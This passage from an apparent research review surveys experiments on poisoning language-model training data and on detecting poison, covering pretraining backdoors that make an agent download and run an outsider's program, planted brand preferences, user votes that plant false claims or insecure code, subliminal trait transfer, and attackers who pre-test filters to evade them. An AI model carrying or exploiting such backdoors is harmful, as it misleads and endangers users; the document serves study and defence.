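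Two experiments from 2026 tested both questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that operates a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an outsider's program when a trigger appeared. The researchers poisoned the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to put each model through fine-tuning, DPO and practice on command-line tasks.

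They first made the poison 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. One trigger was a naturally occurring string, a file path containing a certain company's name. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and in 50.9% of all tries. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, these figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. The test prompts may explain part of the gap, because the file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a program is plausible, while the symbols appeared in unrelated tasks.

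How the poison was written also made a large difference. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Imitation chat transcripts that showed an assistant obeying the trigger achieved only 3.2%. Prose is also harder to filter out, because it has no chat formatting to search for. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor, since the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones.

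But 0.1% of this corpus is roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely at all three model sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts.

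It's hard to say whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for this goal. With 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Such a drop would be unexpected if the required number were fixed. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and chance affects these results a lot. When the researchers repeated the 0.1% experiment with the rare string three times, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

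Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions without using a trigger. They chose three pairs of competitors, such as Boeing and Airbus, and wrote short exchanges that praised one company over the other. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which these exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then swapped the two names in the same statement of praise and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions.

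A clean 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's company 52.5% of the time. Poisoned data raised this by 11 percentage points at the lowest poisoning rate and by about 19 at the two higher rates. After fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned models were only 2 to 3 points above a clean model that had received the same fine-tuning.

The smallest amount of poisoned data that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment contains about as much text as one of the small amounts tried in each of the other two experiments, so the three can be roughly compared.

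| Goal of the attack | Model size (parameters) | Planted tokens | Result before post-training | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 | Attack works | Not tested |
| Preference for a company, no trigger | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 points above clean model | 2.3 points above clean model |
| Malicious command after a rare trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.1% of prompts | 1.4% of prompts |

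About half a million planted tokens were therefore enough to break a model's output on cue, but they did little, at least after post-training, to achieve the two goals an attacker is more likely to have. The figure of 250 documents isn't an estimate of how many it takes to make a finished assistant recommend a product. It isn't a safe minimum either, because an attacker who finds a more efficient way to write the poison may need fewer.

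The effect of model size also differed between experiments. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, with the file-path trigger's success rate rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

An attacker may also want to make a model worse at everything, in which case the natural measure is the share of the training data that is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on data with various shares of poison, ε, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that Δ was roughly Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If a were 1.5, for example, quadrupling the share of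 poison would multiply Δ by eight. Both C and a increased with model size. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies did, so an attack of this kind would need far more than a few hundred documents.

### What an ordinary account can do with votes

Early estimates for preference feedback were also percentages. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that an attacker needed to poison about 5% of the data. A year later, Pathmanathan and colleagues put the figure at 0.5% for DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* These figures depend heavily on the model and the goal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons used for DPO so that a model would speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with a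 Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. It may have failed so often because DPO teaches a model to rank the poisoned answer above the alternative, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write that answer.

In these experiments, the attacker could put poisoned comparisons directly into the dataset. An ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompts and votes can be enough to change what a model treats as true.

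The attacker needs a prompt that makes the model produce the planted claim about half the time and a truthful answer otherwise. The attacker then gives a thumbs up to the claim and a thumbs down to the truth. If the model never produces the claim, the attacker can't upvote it, and if the model always does, upvotes can hardly make the claim more likely. The prompt should also resemble a question that other people will ask, so that what the model learns carries over to their conversations.

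Such prompts were easy to write. GPT-5 produced the planted claim in 43% of tries, and two open models with 7 billion parameters did so in 47% and 68%. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that a more capable model would also produce the claims, and did not train it on any votes.

In the main experiment, they trained Zephyr-7B, one of the two open models, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of comparisons. The planted claims described an animal that does not exist.

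Before the attack, the model chose the planted claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it chose it in 51%, rising to 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the question that other users would ask. Each test offered two options, so 51% is about what random guessing would give. The attack stopped the model from reliably identifying the animal as invented, but the weaker version didn't make it prefer the false claim. When the researchers put the false answers straight into the training data, as someone with inside access could, the model chose the planted claim in 97% of tests. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in any of these cases.

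The researchers also varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data in their experiments with fake financial news. The unpoisoned model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, since small models know little about recent market events. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the rate was 73%. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other matters and don't counteract them.

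This seems to contradict a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite. In that analysis, the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The results probably differ because the attackers' goals differ. The attacker in the analysis wants the trained model to match a complete target he has chosen, so he has to overcome all the honest data. An attacker who plants a false headline has to outweigh only the few honest votes on the same subject.

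The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly answered open questions about the invented animal or the fake news as it had before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave a poisoned answer 16% of the time. People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice figures overstate what a user would notice.

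Computer code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this is easier because the model can already write code with or without the check, so the votes only have to change which version it tends to write. Teaching it that an animal exists means overriding what it learned in pre-training.

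The training method also matters. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported rates of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced, although the researchers call the effects comparable. An operator's exposure to this attack may therefore depend on which method it uses to train on votes.

A program, rather than users of a real product, assigned these votes, and the model then trained on them once. Still, a single determined user could cast 100 votes in an afternoon, which is one reason to score users as well as individual votes.

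### What a filter would have to catch

We can use these numbers to calculate how much a filter helps. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them to reach the training data has to place n/(1−r) on average. An attacker who needs 250 would have to place 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99%, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. For an attacker who needs 100 poisoned votes, the same filters would raise the number he has to place to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

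The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on the size of the attack. If someone publishes 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 90% lets 250 through, which is enough for the gibberish backdoor. The filter would have to catch 96% to reduce the number to 100, which failed in Souly and colleagues' tests.

All of this assumes that the attacker can't adapt. A filter that catches 90% of the poison in a test may catch none of the documents an attacker actually publishes, because he can run the filter first and publish only what passes. He would then need only 250 documents, the same as without the filter. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can do this, since some developers publish their filtering tools. Documents written from one template also tend to pass or fail together, so the filter may remove nearly all of them or almost none, instead of a steady 90%.

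Filters designed to find bad writing also remove some poison. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they edited saved copies of the pages, replacing existing comments with poisoned ones. The software that extracts plain text from pages kept 71.9% of these comments. The filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset, then kept 5.5% of the pages.

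Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300, if the crawler visits those pages and each site accepts the comment. Buying domains that a dataset lists or editing Wikipedia may be even more efficient. However, the poisoned comments averaged fewer than 40 words, and the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study were many times longer, so 250 comments might well be too few.

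The Dolma filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages that still had their original comments. They were rejecting pages for poor quality and hardly distinguished poison from ordinary comments. A developer can tolerate this in pre-training, because deleting a harmless web page does much less harm than banning an innocent user. However, a better-written page carrying the same poison would be more likely to get through.

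Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. Rewriting is therefore more useful against the backdoor that needed only 250 documents than against promotion or targeted falsehoods.

### Small models, few runs and no commercial safeguards

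The largest model in these pre-training experiments has 13 billion parameters, and the model trained on votes has 7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because their attack grew stronger with every increase in model size. Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning results show the opposite trend, so we can't safely use either trend to predict how vulnerable models many times larger would be.

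The experiments also differ in how often they were repeated. Souly and colleagues trained each of their pre-training combinations three times, but Hu and colleagues' results for small amounts of poison, which matter most to a defender, come from single runs. None of the experiments tracks a model through the repeated updates that a commercial chatbot receives. Later rounds of honest feedback might remove a planted claim, or an attacker might vote again after every update.

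The researchers also left out most of the obstacles an operator could put in an attacker's way. Souly and colleagues added their documents directly to the training data, without a crawler or filter. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service, they supplied the entire dataset themselves, which an outsider trying to influence the public version of ChatGPT can't do. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. For instance, a limit on votes per account could force an attacker to create many accounts to cast 100 votes.

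## Experiments on finding poisoned data and poisoned models

A developer who could find the planted documents or votes would not need a model that withstands them. Researchers have tried to find poison by inspecting either the training data or the finished model.

### Removing examples that lower accuracy

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labeled mail. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter learns to treat as signs of spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the most damaging realistic version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

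Their defence, called reject on negative impact, measures how each message affects the filter's accuracy. The defender picks 20 messages at random for training and 50 for testing. He trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect message, then counts how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong. He repeats this with five random selections, averages the results and discards the suspect message if it adds too many errors. Training on so few messages magnifies the effect of adding one, which would be hard to notice among 10,000.

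Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack. Each attack message made the filter misclassify, on average, at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the test set. No ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional errors. A cutoff between these figures catches every attack message and flags no ordinary one. But with only 120 ordinary messages tested, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 2.5%, which would mean 25,000 false flags in a million messages.

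The method failed against a "focused attack", which targets one future message. For example, a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The filter then learns to associate those words with spam, but its accuracy on the test mail hardly changes because the bid isn't in it. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change how the filter classified it 60% of the time.

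Backdoors in language models are hard to catch this way for the same reason, since ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger. The number of training runs required is another obstacle. A training set of 260 billion tokens holds about 155 million documents of the length used in the 250-document study, so five extra training runs per document would mean 775 million runs. Even then, a single poisoned document would probably have no visible effect, because in that study 100 poisoned documents were too few to make the backdoor work.

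### Spectral signatures

Ten years later, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed a method that needs far fewer training runs. They planted backdoors in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 pictures for each of ten labels. In one attack, they added a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird", so that the classifier would call any plane with that pixel a bird.

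The defender first trains a classifier on all the data, including the poison. For each picture, he records the internal representation, a list of numbers that the network computes in one of its later layers. He then takes all the pictures with one label, such as "bird", and finds the line through their average representation along which the representations are most spread out. Each picture's score is the square of its distance from the average along that line. The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores, repeats the process for the other labels and trains a new classifier on what remains.

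The method works because the network must rely on the pixel to classify a plane as a bird. Training therefore amplifies the pixel's effect on the representation until the poisoned pictures lie far from the real birds. The same calculation on the raw pictures did not find the poison, because real pictures differ from one another by much more than a single pixel.

Tran and colleagues reported 36 runs with their main type of network, using various marks and pairs of labels and either 250 or 500 poisoned pictures. The procedure removed every poisoned picture in 20 of the runs. In the worst run, it left 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures. Even so, the new classifier misread 2.0% of the marked test pictures, down from 74.2%. A classifier trained on clean data misread 1.2%.

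The procedure removed many harmless pictures along with the poisoned ones. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and the procedure removes one and a half times that number from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so at least 93% are harmless. Removing all these pictures hardly affected accuracy on clean pictures, but an operator could not treat a picture's removal as evidence against whoever supplied it.

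Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works under certain conditions. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned groups each have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, some cutoff will put fewer than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The required distance is about 11σ for 5% poison and about 77σ for 0.1%. Rarer poison must therefore be farther from the clean average for the guarantee to hold, though the method may still succeed at shorter distances.

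Attackers soon found ways to make poisoned data harder to detect. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned pictures had correct labels and no visible trigger, and their representations were close to those of clean pictures. The researchers helped the defender by revealing which label contained the poison. In each test, 100 of 800 pictures were poisoned, and the spectral signatures method flagged 135. In most tests, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned. In the defender's best test, the method found about half of the poisoned pictures.

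### Attackers who know the filter

Many other filters discard examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them, which flag examples in different ways:

- by their distance from the average of their class
- by that distance measured only along the line between the two classes
- by how badly a trained model fits them
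- by how far they depart from the main patterns in the data
- by their distance from their nearest neighbours

Koh and colleagues first tried existing attacks, which had not been designed with filters in mind, and none got past these filters. They then built attacks designed to evade them. The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to fool, because it treats an example's neighbours as evidence that the example is normal. An attacker can get a poisoned example past it, even one far from all the honest data, by placing several more beside it.

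A few planted examples barely move the average of a class, so the attacker has to keep them within the limits of filters that use that average. Koh and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker does as much damage as possible while keeping every planted example within every limit. To make the calculation manageable, they first chose weights that would make the classifier perform badly on new data while still fitting most of the training data. They then calculated which planted examples would make training produce those weights. The bad classifier fits the planted examples well, so discarding examples that it fits poorly doesn't remove them.

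Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with the defences in place. Both classifiers were simple linear ones, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. Still, the attacks achieve in practice part of what the theory allows in the extreme case, where planted and honest examples are identical.

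### The same filters on language-model data

Researchers still use spectral signatures as a standard defence, including for models that read and write code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small code models. They trained the models to summarise Python functions in a sentence. The trigger was a change that did not affect what the function did, such as a line that never runs. The backdoored model described any function with the trigger as safely loading from the disk.

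Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows the success rate after the defence, first with the settings most researchers use and then with the best of the 28 combinations of settings Le and colleagues tried.

| Trigger | 1% of data poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same code | 0%, best 0% | 98%, best 28% | 100%, best 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 0%, best 0% | 100%, best 4% | 100%, best 99% |
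| Adapted to each function | 0%, best 0% | 0%, best 0% | 39%, best 14% |

The usual settings therefore stopped four of the nine attacks completely and had almost no effect on another four. The best settings did much better, but Le and colleagues identified them by setting off the backdoor and counting how often it worked, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't do. No single combination of settings worked everywhere. At a 1% poisoning rate, scoring examples along ten or more directions reduced the attacks' average success to 11%, while using three or fewer left it at 98%. At higher rates, fewer directions worked slightly better.

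The experiments compared settings that removed 10% or 15% of the data, so when only 1% was poisoned, at least nine in ten of the removed examples were harmless.

They also found that recall, the share of the poison that a filter removes, is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. Recall had a correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. The same recall can leave different amounts of poison. A filter with 90% recall leaves about 0.1% poison in data that started with 1%, but about 1% in data that started with 10%.

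Even a small amount of leftover poisoned data can be enough for an attack to work. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, Le and colleagues chose the settings using what they knew about the attack. Less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, yet the trigger that always used the same code still worked every time. The other two triggers worked 50% and 12.5% of the time.

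A newer approach to preference data is to inspect which concepts a model responds to. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, studied reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a chatbot's answers. They trained two, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of answers from safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each reward model's internal activations. This second network describes each activation as a combination of a few features, here 64 out of 16,384. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as refusing a harmful request.

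Shi and colleagues looked for safety-related features by comparing how strongly each feature responded to the answers that raters chose and to those they rejected. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, which left 32. An answer's score is the sum of its safe features minus the sum of its unsafe ones, adjusted for length. A pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so a low score suggests that the rater may have preferred the less safe answer.

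Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the smaller reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Removing more of the low-scoring pairs gave smaller gains, probably because it also removed rare but informative ones.

An attacker can also use the scores. When Shi and colleagues reversed the choice in the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, about 500 pairs, the smaller model's safety result fell to 83.1. Reversing the top 5% lowered it to 71.8 without harming the model's result on ordinary chat. Reversing a random 5% had no such effect.

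These reversed pairs should be easy to find with the same tool. Swapping a pair's two answers flips the sign of its score, so a pair at the top of the ranking moves to the bottom. But Shi and colleagues did not test whether their method finds planted pairs, so it has no measured false-positive rate for attacks. An attacker could also reverse pairs with scores near zero, whose scores would barely change, and the reward model that supplies the features might itself have been trained on poisoned data. Votes for answers that praise a brand would have no particular safety score.

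### Traits that pass through unrelated-looking data

All these filters depend on the planted examples differing measurably from the rest. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where a reader would not know what to look for. A teacher model with a trait such as a preference for owls writes strings of random-looking numbers. A student model trained on those numbers develops a stronger preference for owls too.

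One hypothesis is that the teacher that prefers owls is slightly more likely to produce certain numbers, and that those numbers are linked to owls in the weights from which both models started. Training the student to imitate the numbers would then also strengthen its preference for owls. A student with different starting weights would lack those links. Consistent with this, the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on numbers from GPT-4o. If the hypothesis is right, subliminal learning would be of little use to an attacker who can't get a copy of the victim's model.

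Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed much of that limitation by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They took about 52,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public dataset for fine-tuning assistants, and told a teacher model to answer them briefly while feeling positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". They also had another language model rate each remaining answer three times for signs of favouring the target, and deleted the answer if any rating was above zero.

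The remaining answers look harmless. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°", and another explains an API as "A software intermediary." But models trained on them began to name the target when the researchers asked for their favourites. The attack worked for nearly all combinations of two teachers, four students and four targets, including those where the student and teacher came from different companies. In another test, with a Gemma teacher and Ronald Reagan as the target, a Qwen model named him in 96% of its answers, a Llama model in 74% and a newer Gemma model in 6%. The same models never named him after training on a clean version of the data.

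Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included spectral signatures, three related methods and a comparison of word frequencies. Some had information that no real operator would have. In one, a language model checked the data after reading a full description of the attack and its target. In another, a classifier trained directly on poisoned examples sorted answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. None of the defences reliably stopped the attack, although the researchers confirmed that several stop more conventional poisoning.

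The preference also came through after another model reworded every answer. Some of the original wording may have hinted faintly at its origin. For instance, the informed judge removed a list of things people forget for a party because it included "bin liners", which the rewording changed to "trash bags". But British vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, since the attack still worked after the rewording.

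In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning dataset was poisoned, which gave the attacker a great deal of control. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The 250-document study found the opposite. A plausible reason is that ordinary answers counteract a preference spread across many responses, whereas clean text never contradicts a rare trigger. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole dataset for others to adopt, and seems a poor choice for someone who can only plant a few web pages.

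The choice of prompts also mattered. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open prompts. A developer who adopts an outside dataset could therefore reduce the risk by writing its own answers to the open-ended prompts, though nobody has tested this.

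### Inspecting the finished model

Even if the data look clean, a defender can examine the model trained on them. Li and colleagues note that defences of this kind generally need access to the model's weights and a small set of clean examples. A firm that only rents a model over the internet can't access the weights, so it must rely on the developer or test the model with prompts.

One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. With a classifier, the defender takes some clean inputs and, for each category, searches for the smallest change that makes the model put all of them in that category. He uses the model's weights to work out which changes push the output towards the category. If changing one pixel is enough for "bird", but every other category requires changing half the picture, that change is probably a trigger.

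The search is harder with a chatbot. It has no short list of categories, so the defender must guess what the backdoor makes the model do, such as writing gibberish or running a program. Trying every trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 triggers of just three tokens, and a trigger can also be a subject or a style of writing. False alarms are likely too, because a search would report natural features that work like triggers, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet models.

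A defender can also probe the model's internal activations while it runs. The defender collects activations from inputs that set off the bad behaviour and from inputs that don't, then trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier can then raise an alarm before the model has finished its answer. The main difficulty is getting the examples, because a defender who already has inputs that contain the trigger has solved much of the problem. The defender could use examples of similar misbehaviour instead, but this assumes that the hidden behaviour produces similar activations.

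Further training on clean data requires no knowledge of the attack. It doesn't flag any data or model as poisoned, so it produces no false positives, but the developer also doesn't learn whether there was anything to remove. Fendley and colleagues use the term "persistence" for how well an attack survives such training and other new conditions.

How well poisoning survives training on clean data varies greatly. Such training removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted, but Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor still worked afterwards, presumably because clean data without the trigger contain no examples of the right response to it. Some defenders therefore also disable parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then retrain the rest to repair any damage.

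Finally, a defender can question the model. Draganov and colleagues audited their poisoned models in three ways. They asked directly about favourites, and they used Petri, a framework in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. With models whose weights were public, they also wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model complete it. These audits sometimes revealed an attack, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password, because the auditor didn't know it.

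### Biases with no trigger

Most of this research is on backdoors, but an attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend a product to everyone doesn't need a trigger. In their review, Fendley and colleagues describe such attacks as having an "identity trigger", meaning the attacker changes nothing in the user's prompt. Many of the detection methods don't apply to these attacks.

| Method | What the defender needs | Use against a bias with no trigger |
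|---|---|---|
| Reject on negative impact | The data, trusted test examples and several training runs per example | Works only if the bias lowers accuracy on the test examples |
| Spectral signatures | The data, representations from a model and an estimate of the amount of poison | Failed against Phantom Transfer |
| Language model as judge | The data | Failed against Phantom Transfer |
| Scoring preference pairs by features | The data and the reward model's activations | Limited to subjects the features cover, and untested on planted pairs |
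| Trigger reconstruction | The weights and some clean inputs | None, since there is no trigger to find |
| Activation probes | The activations and examples of the bad behaviour | Depends on having examples of the bias |
| Further training on clean data | The weights and clean data | Can weaken the bias without revealing it |
| Questioning the model | The ability to send it prompts | Sometimes reveals the bias |

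Questioning is the most promising of these because a bias without a trigger has to show up in ordinary answers, but a small bias takes many questions to find. The preference that Graf and colleagues planted was 11.2 percentage points before clean fine-tuning and 2.3 afterwards. Suppose an auditor compares a suspect model with a clean one that favours each company about half the time, and wants the gap to exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The auditor would need to ask each model about 160 questions to confirm the larger gap and about 3,800 to confirm the smaller one.

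This assumes the auditor knows which companies to ask about and has a clean model for comparison. If he tests 1,000 pairs of companies because he doesn't know the target, about 50 pairs will cross the same threshold by chance. He can eliminate most of these false alarms by retesting those pairs with new questions. The clean model is harder to obtain, since the developer would have to train it on data known to be free of the same poison.

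A bias that appears again on retesting may still have arisen without poisoning, because the people who wrote about Airbus and Boeing may have preferred Airbus. To rule that out, the auditor would need to know who supplied the text or the votes.

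## Experiments on telling malicious users from ordinary ones

An operator that knows who supplied an example can judge it by that person's other contributions. A single wrong label may be a mistake, but nine wrong labels out of ten suggest that the person is hostile or doesn't care at all about accuracy. Researchers have tested this idea on simulated users whose motives they assigned, and in simulated attacks on a public chatbot ranking.

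### SafetyMix and its trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a benchmark built at Meta to compare ways of learning from a crowd that includes both "helpers" and "trolls". The task is to train a classifier with 128 million parameters to distinguish safe remarks from unsafe ones, such as insults. Each simulated user contributes and labels about ten remarks. Crowdworkers had written the remarks for an earlier study, so the researchers knew the correct labels and could falsify them to suit each type of user. They trained on only 200 remarks, from about 20 users, because more data would have made the task too easy.

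Helpers label everything correctly. There are six kinds of troll:

- Standard trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time.
- Master trolls do the same, but with remarks that are hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
- Lazy trolls pick 80% of their labels at random, so about 40% of their labels are wrong.
- Safe trolls call everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submit only unsafe remarks that are hard to recognise, and call them safe.

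In every removal method, the defender first splits the training data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for every part shows how well each label fits the rest of the data. Removal by example deletes every label that disagrees with the prediction. Removal by user deletes everything from any user whose labels disagree too often. The combined method removes the worst users and then deletes any remaining labels that disagree with the predictions.

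Ju and colleagues also designed a softer method, which scores each example x as

a·f(x) + (1−a)·g(the user's other examples).

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other examples, and a determines how much the example itself counts. The defender deletes examples that score below some cutoff. Suppose a = 0.5 and two users submit the same example with the same label, for which f(x) = 0.6. If the first user's other examples average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.40. With a cutoff of 0.5, the defender would keep the first user's example and delete the second's.

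The table shows the final classifier's error rate when half the users were trolls. Guessing would give 50%. "Perfect removal" means the researchers removed the trolls using their own knowledge of who they were.

| Users | No defence | By example | By user | By user and example | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
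| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method eliminated most of the damage from standard trolls. Removing whole users worked less well than removing single examples, partly because even a troll who lies 80% of the time supplies some correct labels.

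The combined method also deleted a lot of good data. It caught 83% of the standard trolls' bad examples, but only 54% of what it deleted was bad. With random deletion, the figure would have been 50% if a troll's correct labels count as bad, and 40% if they don't. The classifier improved anyway, because a false label does more harm than a missing one. But the deletions would be a poor basis for banning users, even in this experiment, where half the users were trolls. If one user in a thousand were a troll, nearly everything the method deleted would be good data.

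None of the removal methods worked against gaslight trolls. The error rate was 21% without a defence and rose to between 28% and 38% with removal. Ju and colleagues think part of the reason is that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult remarks, so the classifier learned from the trolls and tended to agree with them. Removal by example caught only 12% of the trolls' remarks, and 71% of what it deleted was honest. Everything that removal by user deleted came from trolls, yet it produced the highest error rate. Catching trolls evidently doesn't guarantee a better classifier, at least with so little data. Blending each label with the classifier's own prediction, without deleting anything, left the error rate at 21%.

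This failure matters because a gaslight troll resembles someone who votes for a planted claim on a subject that few honest users raise. In both cases, the defender has little honest data to contradict the lie.

### Real conversations with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues then tried the soft score on conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers considered 31% of the users' messages poor, and 42% of those (about 13% of the total) rude or inappropriate. For the test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and a message counted as "troll-like" if at least two of them judged it so.

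The users had not labelled anything, so f came from an existing safety classifier's output for the message. Including the user's other messages in the score gave a better combination of precision and recall than judging each message alone, which agrees with most of the SafetyMix results.

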